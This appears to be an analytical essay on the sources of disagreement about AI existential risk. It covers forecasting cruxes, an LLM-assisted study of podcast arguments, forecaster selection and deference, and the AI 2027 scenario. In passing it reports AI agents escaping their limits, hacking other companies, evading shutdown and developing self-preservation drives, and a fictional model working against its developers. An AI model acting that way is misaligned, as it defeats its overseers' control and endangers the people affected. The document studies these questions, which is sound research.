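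|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 2.43% | 0% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 2.04% | 0% |
| Most people who have thought carefully about alignment accept a solution in principle | 1.51% | 0.01% |
| METR finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 1.35% | 0.90% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 0.43% | 1.15% |
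| Superforecasters are over 90% sure that a technology able to kill everyone will exist by 2100 | 0% | 0.45% |
| A developer disables an expensive AI after it seeks power | 0.38% | 0.04% |

Both groups put the chance that alignment would be solved by 2030 at 5%. If it were solved, the median concerned participant would lower their estimate of the risk of catastrophe from 25% to 2%, while the median sceptic would stay at 0.1%. The sceptics' low estimate evidently didn't depend on alignment being solved. But a panel chosen by the concerned group would have decided whether it had been, so some sceptics may have distrusted that panel.

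Each group's most informative question for 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If the alignment researchers halved their estimates, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall to 6%, and if they didn't, it would rise to about 32%. The sceptics' estimate wouldn't change. Rosenberg and colleagues think most participants took a change of mind among people they trusted as a sign of important new evidence. Neither group gave as much weight to changes of mind among the other side's experts.

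The groups do differ, but less clearly than the ranking suggests. Rosenberg and colleagues ranked questions by raw score. If the questions are ranked instead by the share of uncertainty each removes, the METR question comes second for the sceptics, and it is also among the concerned group's top five. With only 11 people on each side, many of the differences between questions could be due to chance.

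A more important exception is the question about explosive growth by 2070. Its answer would remove 8.93% of a typical concerned participant's uncertainty, nearly four times as much as the best question about alignment researchers. The ranking excludes it because its deadline is 40 years later than the others. The comparison isn't quite fair, since a later deadline gives any question more chance to be informative, but the most informative question for the concerned group was still about AI's economic effects rather than alignment.

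### Which cruxes have moved since 2023

The participants made these forecasts before nearly everything that now dominates the debate had happened. Most of the questions won't formally close until 2030, but events in 2026 bear on several of them.

AI's ability to solve new mathematical problems has changed most clearly. The sceptics gave AI a 20% chance of doing this by 2030, higher than the concerned group's 10%. By Todd's account, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026, which meets the forecast's condition on any ordinary reading. But the concerned group had said that such success would leave its risk estimate at 20%, and the sceptics had said 0.12%, almost exactly where each group ended the project. If those answers were accurate, one of the largest surprises about capabilities since 2023 should hardly have changed their disagreement.

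Later events also bear on the question of whether a power-seeking AI would be disabled by 2030, which the concerned group had given a 30% chance and the sceptics 5%. The question counted autonomous hacking as power-seeking. After an unreleased model broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI temporarily restricted its most advanced models, though it is arguable whether that amounts to disabling a system.

Agents that escaped their limits inside OpenAI and hacked other companies also showed some of the three abilities in the METR question, but the answer is positive only if an evaluator concludes that models have all three. Paul Christiano, one of the five alignment researchers whose opinions the concerned group would follow, raised his short-term estimates of the risk in autumn 2026. The sceptics put the probability of an enforced international pause of at least six months at 3%, and the concerned group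 put it at 5%. The pauses of 2026 were voluntary and lasted weeks.

The participants' present beliefs can't be reliably calculated from their 2023 answers. Members of the concerned group often said that new policies would hardly affect their estimates, but several then lowered them because policymakers had started to pay attention. After ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant said the risk would be 37% if there were two AI accidents, the second deadlier than the first. After an hour's thought, the median was 17%, below the group's starting estimate. Some had presumably decided that visible disasters would provoke a useful response.

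### Comparing arguments on a podcast

An adversarial collaboration needs people who are willing to take part. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, instead compared the arguments of people who may never have met. They used nearly every episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a series of long interviews, from April 2018 to March 2026. Two language models, DeepSeek and Anthropic's Claude, did each task separately, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then compared their answers and decided on a final version. For existential risk, the method had four steps:

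1. The models summarised what each guest had said about AI's risks and effects.
2. They divided each argument into a conclusion and its premises, and labelled every premise as a current fact, a forecast, a cause, a value judgement or a definition. They also added premises that a guest had left unstated but that the argument needed.
3. They paired each of the 87 optimistic conclusions with each of the 106 pessimistic ones, left out pairs from the same speaker, and asked whether one person could consistently hold both. In 7,526 of the 9,182 remaining pairs, the answer was no.
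4. They looked for the premises that clashed. A clash counted as a root if it would remain after the pair had settled their other differences.

In the comparison of Yann LeCun with Roman Yampolskiy, LeCun argued that the dangers are manageable, and Yampolskiy argued that permanent control of superintelligence is impossible. The models found seven disagreements, three of them root disagreements: whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, whether good AIs could stop rogue ones, and whether the historical pattern of people finding countermeasures applies to a disaster that allows no second chance. The other four, including one about whether developers can build obedience into AI, followed from the disagreement about gradual improvement. The two men agreed that extinction would be unacceptable.

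Across all the pairs, the roots of disagreement were mostly about causes and forecasts. The table compares these roots with the mix of premises in the arguments. The two would be expected to match if every kind of premise were equally likely to cause a clash.

| Type of premise | Share of root clashes | Share of all premises |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecast | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Current or past fact | 19.0% | 38.6% |
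| Value judgement | 11.1% | 16.6% |
| Definition | 4.0% | 5.5% |

Forecasts caused more than twice their share of the clashes, while facts caused only half of theirs. The root causes also varied by subject. Forecasts made up nearly half of them in arguments about jobs, and value judgements made up almost a third in arguments about relationships with AI.

Koçak and colleagues conclude that the dispute about existential risk is mainly about what will happen and how the world works, and only secondarily about values. They note that the results of the adversarial collaboration also support this. But this leaves open whether the dispute is about capabilities or alignment, because people can disagree about causes and forecasts in both areas. For example, "training on rewards makes AI seek power" is a causal claim about alignment, and "a shortage of chips slows AI research" is a causal claim about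 capabilities. In the LeCun example, the main root of the disagreement combines the speed of progress with people's ability to keep up.

The 12,761 root clashes also come from fewer than 200 conclusions, each appearing in many pairs. Koçak and colleagues allowed for this in their margins of error and found that causal premises were over-represented by 11.5 percentage points (95% interval 6.4 to 16.9). No statistical correction can account for the dates of the interviews, though. The method can pair a guest from 2018 with one from 2026, and some of these pairs might agree today, because the earlier guest spoke before the evidence changed. This would tend to exaggerate disagreement about forecasts.

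The machine coding was good but imperfect. For existential risk, both worker models identified the final version's clash 74% of the time, and when they did, they agreed on its type in 85% of cases. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation. They didn't check the classification of clashes, and their test wasn't entirely new because it reused 30 summaries from an earlier round of checking.

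### Takeoff and control in the guests' arguments

A separate part of the podcast study is more directly about capabilities and alignment. The models grouped arguments that relied on the same causal story, and Koçak and colleagues then sorted these stories by hand under five underlying questions. The table shows the number of arguments under each question.

| Underlying question | Optimistic | Pessimistic | Total |
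|---|---|---|---|
| How quickly could decisive AI capability emerge? (takeoff) | 21 | 35 | 56 |
| Can people engineer AI's motives, alignment and control? | 29 | 35 | 64 |
| Is the danger human misuse or AI acting for itself? | 12 | 16 | 28 |
| Will AI protect humanity or succeed it? | 20 | 16 | 36 |
| Is precaution premature or overdue? | 19 | 13 | 32 |

Only slightly more arguments fell under control than under takeoff, and the pessimists made equal numbers under each. Taken at face value, these counts don't support the idea that the dispute is mainly about alignment and control.

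The result depends heavily on how the arguments are sorted, however. The takeoff heading includes 11 pessimistic arguments that runaway technology will outpace human control and 10 that self-improving AI will escape it. These 21 could just as well go under control. Moving them there would leave 35 arguments under takeoff and 85 under control, and pessimists would favour control by four to one. Many pessimists evidently regard speed as dangerous because it makes control harder, so their arguments can't be neutrally counted under just one heading.

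The two sides' most common arguments differ more clearly. Pessimists most often argued that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue its own goals and eliminate humanity (12 speakers, 14 arguments). Optimists most often argued that there is no credible path to superintelligence in the near term (10 speakers, 10 arguments). Their next most common argument was that the danger comes from human misuse and not from AI acting for itself (8 speakers). Under the control heading, optimists most often argued that people's desire to dominate comes from evolution, and that AI would have no such desire because people design it (5 speakers).

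### Does each side name its own doubt?

Judging by these leading arguments, people seem to explain the dispute by whatever they themselves doubt. Pessimists talk about control because they doubt that anyone can control superintelligence, while optimists talk about capabilities because they doubt that it is coming soon. The adversarial collaboration partly supports this. The concerned group expected AI to displace people by about 2045 and was most open to persuasion about alignment, while the sceptics wanted to see dangerous abilities and behaviour demonstrated.

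If this pattern is general, a community of mostly worried people could sincerely report that alignment is the main uncertainty. The report would describe its members' own doubts, as the private-doubt claim holds, but not their disagreement with outsiders who expected much slower change.

The evidence for the pattern is mixed. Optimistic podcast guests made more arguments about control than about takeoff, though their most common single argument was about takeoff. The concerned forecasters' most informative question was about economic growth. A debater's leading argument is also a poor guide to their doubts. Someone who denies the danger needs to refute only one step in the case for it, and may choose to argue that there will be no superintelligence because that would make the other steps irrelevant. To argue that the danger is real, a person has to explain how it would cause harm, which will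 naturally involve a loss of control. Podcast guests may also choose arguments that suit the host's questions or a general audience.

Neither study asked people directly what they thought the dispute was about. The closest evidence is the survey at the end of the adversarial collaboration, in which participants named the best arguments on each side. Members of both groups gave reasons to do with capabilities and reasons to do with alignment or control. The concerned group cited rapid progress and the difficulty of alignment. The sceptics said that 2100 was too soon for AI dangerous enough to cause extinction, and that people would probably solve the problems of alignment and control.

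Their lists differed more in what each side thought it had to prove. Several sceptics said that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while the concerned group said that many things would have to go right for it to survive, much as Soares had argued against Carlsmith. Rosenberg and colleagues see this as part of a deeper difference in worldview. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments and started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to other species after humans arrived.

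Readers who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary disputed that interpretation. One objected that the concerned group's trust in long arguments would count as a worldview only if it extended to other subjects, and otherwise might be special pleading. Another suggested that anyone who predicts a break with history has to rely on theory, whatever their general outlook, because there are no precedents to cite. A third noticed that the sceptics' summary of the concerned group's case included the arguments about fast progress and difficult alignment but left out the claim that survival requires many things to go right, which makes survival the outcome that needs explaining.

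## Selection, deference and habit among forecasters

Most people who publish estimates of AI risk are worried about it, and many of them know one another. They might name alignment as the main uncertainty because the field attracts people with similar timelines, because its members copy each other's timelines, or because they are used to presenting the problem one way.

### Who joins the field

Selection starts well before anyone works on AI risk. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that people who expect rapid progress are more likely to become AI researchers, and that those who think human-level AI is feasible soon are more likely to specialise in it. In the predictions AI Impacts analysed, which are now old, the median AGI researcher gave a date for human-level AI about two decades earlier than the median among other AI researchers.

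To see how this affects disagreement, suppose that AI timelines and beliefs about alignment are unrelated and contribute equally to the differences in risk estimates among all AI experts. Suppose also that the experts' predicted dates are normally distributed around 2045 with a standard deviation of ten years, and that only the quarter with the earliest dates, those before about 2038, go to work on AI risk.

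| | All experts | Quarter with the earliest dates |
|---|---|---|
| Average date | 2045 | 2032 |
| Standard deviation of dates | 10 years | 4.9 years |
| Variance in risk due to dates | 1 | 0.24 |
| Variance in risk due to alignment | 1 | 1 |
| Alignment's share of the total | 50% | 81% |

The cut-off lies 0.674 standard deviations below the overall average, and the selected group's average lies 1.271 below it. The standard formula for a truncated normal distribution gives the group a variance of 1 + 0.674 × 1.271 − 1.271², or 0.24. Alignment's share is then 1 ÷ 1.24, or about 81%, even though no forecaster has changed their mind.

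Members of this group disagree with each other mostly about alignment, but they differ from the other three-quarters of experts mainly on dates. Those other experts have an average date of 2049 and, on average, the same beliefs about alignment, so the whole difference between the two groups' average risk estimates comes from dates.

In February 2026, 59 people attending the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders of work on AI and other existential risks, gave forecasts for publication. The middle half of their median dates for AGI fell between 2031 and 2036. Their estimates of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 ran from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%. People with earlier dates tended to give higher risks, but the correlation was only 0.25, so dates would account for about 6% of the variance in risk. In a 2023 survey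 of AI researchers, by contrast, the middle half of the dates for full automation ran from about 2045 to some time after 2120. The comparison is rough because the milestones differ and AI had advanced a good deal by 2026.

AGI timelines still mattered to what people at the summit wanted done. Those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards putting more resources into preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, and those who expected it later leaned towards fewer.

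The effect in the example depends on selecting people by their dates. If the field instead recruited the quarter of experts with the highest overall risk estimates, the variance from dates and the variance from alignment would both fall to 0.62, and alignment's share would stay at half. Worry does seem to draw people in. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard event and found a median risk estimate of about 50% before anyone had spoken, compared with 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. Self-selection probably explains part of that gap, but the questions were also worded differently and asked more than two years apart.

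AGI researchers may instead have given earlier dates because they knew more, as AI Impacts concedes, and most forecasters have underestimated AI since 2022. The wide spread in outsiders' dates may also exaggerate how much they disagree. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that researchers' median date moved by more than 69 years when a survey asked about "full automation of labor" instead of AI that could do most human jobs as well as a typical person. People whose answers depend that much on wording probably haven't thought the question through, and some of the spread in their answers would disappear if they did.

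Publication may partly hide the effect of selection. People mostly bother to state beliefs that they think others don't hold, according to AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions*, so very early and very late dates are both more likely to be published. Published dates could therefore vary more than the beliefs of people who work in the field.

The selection explanation would be doubtful if newcomers' dates varied as much as the wider profession's. If it is right, dates should also correlate with estimates of risk more strongly outside the field than inside it, which a survey could check.

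### Tools and agents

Field's survey allows a direct comparison of safety researchers with other AI experts. Most of the people he invited had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. The answers formed two clusters. People in the first saw AI as a controllable tool that would have no goals of its own and could be turned off, and they thought warnings of catastrophe were overstated. They also tended to want AGI sooner. People in the second saw AI as an uncontrollable agent that would develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and they were more likely to be safety researchers.

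The table compares the two professions' average agreement with six statements, on a scale from 1 to 5. The last column shows the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation of all answers to that statement.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 1.0 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 1.0 |
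| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 1.2 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 1.4 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 2.57 | 3.09 | 0.5 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 0.3 |

The two groups differed widely about capabilities (the first two rows) and control (the third), but much less about what goals AIs will have, which is the question closest to alignment. More than half of all respondents expected self-preservation drives to emerge, but only 27% thought existing methods could produce AGI. Safety researchers would therefore be mostly wrong to assume that the academics in this sample are relaxed because they trust AI's motives.

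Only 10% of those invited responded, though, so the sample may over-represent people with an interest in safety. The safety researchers' averages are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered these questions. If one of the seven had answered 3 instead of 1, the average would have risen by 0.29. The survey also predates the results of 2026, which may have changed many academics' minds about whether AGI is far off.

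Field thinks some scepticism comes from not knowing the literature. Only 21% of respondents knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, meaning the prediction that AIs with quite different goals would seek many of the same things, such as staying switched on. Among people familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest.

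The data give this explanation limited support. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that the risks are overstated, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. Respondents hardly changed their answers after reading a short passage, which in some cases was a warning about AI from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The correlation may arise because people who already find the danger plausible read more about it. Learning these terms is also part of joining the field, so familiarity may reflect membership as much as understanding of the arguments. The safety researchers knew slightly less about some standard machine-learning concepts than their colleagues did.

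### Borrowed dates

A community can also come to agree on dates because its members copy them. In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, Clarke (2022) suspected that few people who quoted a date had worked it out themselves. If they rarely said where they got it, others would count each repetition as new evidence, even though all the repetitions might trace back to "the same (e.g.) ten people".

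In October 2022, Clarke then surveyed 91 users of two online forums, the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, about whom they deferred to most on timelines. The two most common answers were the respondents themselves and Ajeya Cotra, each at least twice as common as any other. Next came Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky. The organisers grouped Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky together because their views rested on similar arguments, so there may have been fewer independent sources than names. Respondents rarely named Metaculus or the large surveys of AI researchers, so the views they borrowed came mostly from people inside their own community.

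The respondents were volunteers, and they listed names without saying how much weight they gave each one. "Myself" is also an attractive answer. One respondent who had probably given it later wrote that they had thought their view was their own, but that it owed a great deal to Cotra's and Kokotajlo's published dates, which they had picked up from people around them.

Copying makes a group's average look more reliable than it is. Take 100 forecasters whose individual errors are independent and have a standard deviation of ten years. The error in their average date has a standard deviation of one year. If only ten of them make their own estimates and nine others copy each one, that standard deviation rises to 3.2 years. The 100 dates would be about as spread out in both cases, so nobody could detect the copying from the spread.

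Partial copying does reduce the spread. If everyone moves halfway from their own date towards one well-known forecast, the variance falls to a quarter. In the earlier example, that would raise alignment's share of the disagreement from 50% to 80%, almost exactly as selecting the earliest quarter did. But selection always makes the average date earlier, while copying moves it towards whichever forecaster people admire, who might be a sceptic.

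Copying has this effect only if people copy dates more than they copy beliefs about alignment. That seems plausible, since a year is easy to repeat and alignment difficulty has no agreed scale. But Clarke thought people were copying each other's p(doom) as well. If they copied everything equally, the group would disagree less overall, but alignment's share of the disagreement would stay the same.

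People may not notice that they are deferring. In the discussion of Clarke's post, one commenter pointed out that when someone gives technical reasons for a date, listeners think they are weighing the reasons, but they have heard only the ones the speaker chose to pass on. Another recalled asking more than a dozen people in 2018 why they thought AI would soon reach a certain ability. They said that clever people they trusted had told them so. A couple of those people had in turn heard it from others, and ultimately from Demis Hassabis. The prediction came true about a year later, but their agreement had amounted to only one piece of evidence.

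In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a study of how ideas of this kind spread, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues describe a community that sustains itself through web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research and prize competitions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on their work to describe close-knit networks, shared jargon and heavy reliance on trust and reputation, which together risk producing a monoculture. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* raises a similar concern, that researchers who built their own institutions outside academia avoided its problems but may have lost some of its strengths.

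These accounts make it plausible that forecasters copy one another, but they don't measure how much, and most academic fields also rely on trust and reputation. Ahmed and colleagues open with an imagined student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence* and the forums, and later goes to work on language models at a technology company. If she ends up expecting AGI by 2032, she may have picked up that view from the group, or she may have joined because she already held it.

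Following forecasters over time would help to separate deference from independent responses to the same evidence. Researchers could combine repeated surveys with data on who works with whom, such as the co-authorship network of 4,564 safety and ethics researchers in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025). If people defer to colleagues, a researcher's forecast should move towards those of new collaborators even in months without important results. If it moves only when new evidence appears, deference has little effect.

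The members of the AI Futures Project changed their forecasts together in November 2026. They may have been copying each other, but they had also all just read the same report from METR. As recently as August, Kokotajlo and Lifland had disagreed by more than two years despite working together, so they were not in the habit of adopting each other's dates.

### One path, two endings

Many people know this debate through *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). The story follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, as its AI takes over more and more of its own development. Millions of people had read it by mid-2026, including the US vice president, JD Vance, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

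AI 2027 follows a single storyline until October 2027. OpenBrain has a superhuman coder by March and a superhuman AI researcher by August. Then its staff find signs that their best model, Agent-4, is working against them. A committee of company leaders and officials has to decide whether to stop using it, and the reader chooses the outcome. If the committee carries on, the AI eventually kills nearly everyone. If it votes to slow down, OpenBrain returns to weaker models whose reasoning people can read, and humans stay in control. This choice about how to respond to misalignment decides whether humanity survives, but slowing down delays superintelligence by only four months, from December 2027 to April 2028.

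Kokotajlo and colleagues say they wrote AI 2027 without aiming for a particular ending. They wrote it period by period, asking each time what would most plausibly come next, and this led to a catastrophe. They then wrote a second branch to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. They found a version closer to what they would recommend, in which the US and China both stopped and spent between one and twenty years or more on alignment, too hard to write realistically. The published story therefore left out an ending in which the date might have moved by decades.

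The AI Futures Project did not regard the single path in its *AI 2027* as certain. In side notes, *AI 2027* gives about a year for AI to go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at everything, but says this could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, a range of ten weeks to five years. The group later added a notice that 2027 had been its most likely single year and that its median dates were somewhat later. One co-author put the story's dates at about the 20th percentile of his own forecast.

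Readers who skip the notes won't see this uncertainty, because the plot varies only in what people do about a misaligned AI. Some critics focused on the two endings. Sergey, in *LessDoom*, broadly accepted the dates but objected to the endings, which lead to either abundance or extinction despite the disclaimers. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025) praised the scenario's emphasis on self-improving AI but called only the catastrophic ending realistic, because the other relied on "wildly optimistic miracles". Other readers focused on capabilities. One told the co-author that he mainly disagreed about speed, since nobody knew how long it would take to overcome the remaining obstacles to AGI.

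These reactions can't show that readers learned from the format where the uncertainty lies, because people who already cared most about alignment would also have written about the fork. It is also natural to put the fork there, because a committee can vote on whether to keep using a model but not on how hard the next breakthrough will be. A more informative test would randomly assign readers to *AI 2027* as published or to a version that branches on whether research stalls or speeds up, with the response to misalignment held the same. If both groups gave the same account of what experts disagree about, the format would have had little effect.

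Forecasters can also build scenarios that start from uncertainty about capabilities. The five scenarios in the Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* differ in whether automated research brings rapid growth or progress levels off, and in whether one developer dominates or several compete. Each scenario then splits into two endings.

The AI Futures Project changed its format in July 2026 with *AI 2040*, a plan in which decisive action by the US and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the proposal as a "verified slowdown". *AI 2040* attributes the uncertainty about dates to politics, so it illustrates the delay claim, whereas *AI 2027* was closer to the risk claim. Both stories set in advance how fast technology would progress without intervention.

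### Telling convention from evidence

A convention can form because it fits the evidence. Since capabilities are easier to measure than alignment, people might reasonably conclude that alignment is the larger unknown, and then stop explaining why. A newcomer who picked up that conclusion from colleagues would still be right, as were the people who repeated Hassabis's prediction in 2018. Showing that someone copied the usual explanation doesn't refute it. A useful test has to use cases where sound judgement and social habit would lead to different answers.

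| Comparison | If the evidence explains the convention | If social causes explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders and equally well-informed outsiders say what their own uncertainty is about | Both groups mostly name alignment | Outsiders name capabilities more often |
| The same people before and after they join the field | Their explanation changes when new results appear | It was already the insiders' explanation (selection), or it drifts towards colleagues' (deference) |
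| The same people before and after a surprise about capabilities | They give capabilities more weight | They go on giving the same explanation (habit) |

The first comparison needs outsiders who know the subject well. Wennerberg (2026, *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*) asked at a book talk by the technology critic Paris Marx why people worried about extinction and people protesting against data centres have so little to do with each other, and the audience laughed. Marx has called the apocalyptic scenarios a science-fiction storyline that makes AI companies' products seem more powerful than they are. Critics like this disagree with insiders about capabilities, because they doubt that superintelligence is coming at all, but many may not have looked closely at the evidence.

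The sceptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration are a better comparison. They had studied the subject at length, and signs of dangerous abilities or power-seeking would have changed their minds more than a solution to alignment would. This is only weak evidence for the social explanations, because the organisers had picked people who disagreed with the insiders. A stronger test would be to recruit outsiders without regard to their views, pay them to study the same material, and then ask what they were unsure about.

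No comparable data track people as they join the field. The summit survey polled its respondents long after they had joined. One critic also complained that the organisers had invited people partly for their shared outlook and had circulated memos by prominent members before the survey. An organiser replied that many attendees had thought about the questions well beforehand and had probably answered before reading most of the memos.

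A surprise of the kind needed for the last comparison came in the autumn of 2026. After the AI Futures Project moved its forecast to 2027, the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris wrote, in a passage that Wennerberg quotes, that there was perhaps a 20% chance of misalignment ending normal life within a year, through death, enslavement or the surrounding chaos. The news was about capabilities, but he described the danger as misalignment. He may not have done so out of habit, because misalignment may well be what would cause the harm even if the main uncertainty is whether such an AI will exist in a year. To find out whether his uncertainty was mainly about capabilities or alignment, somebody would have to ask him how far his 20% would fall if he learned that AI progress was about to stall, and how far if he learned that alignment was solved.
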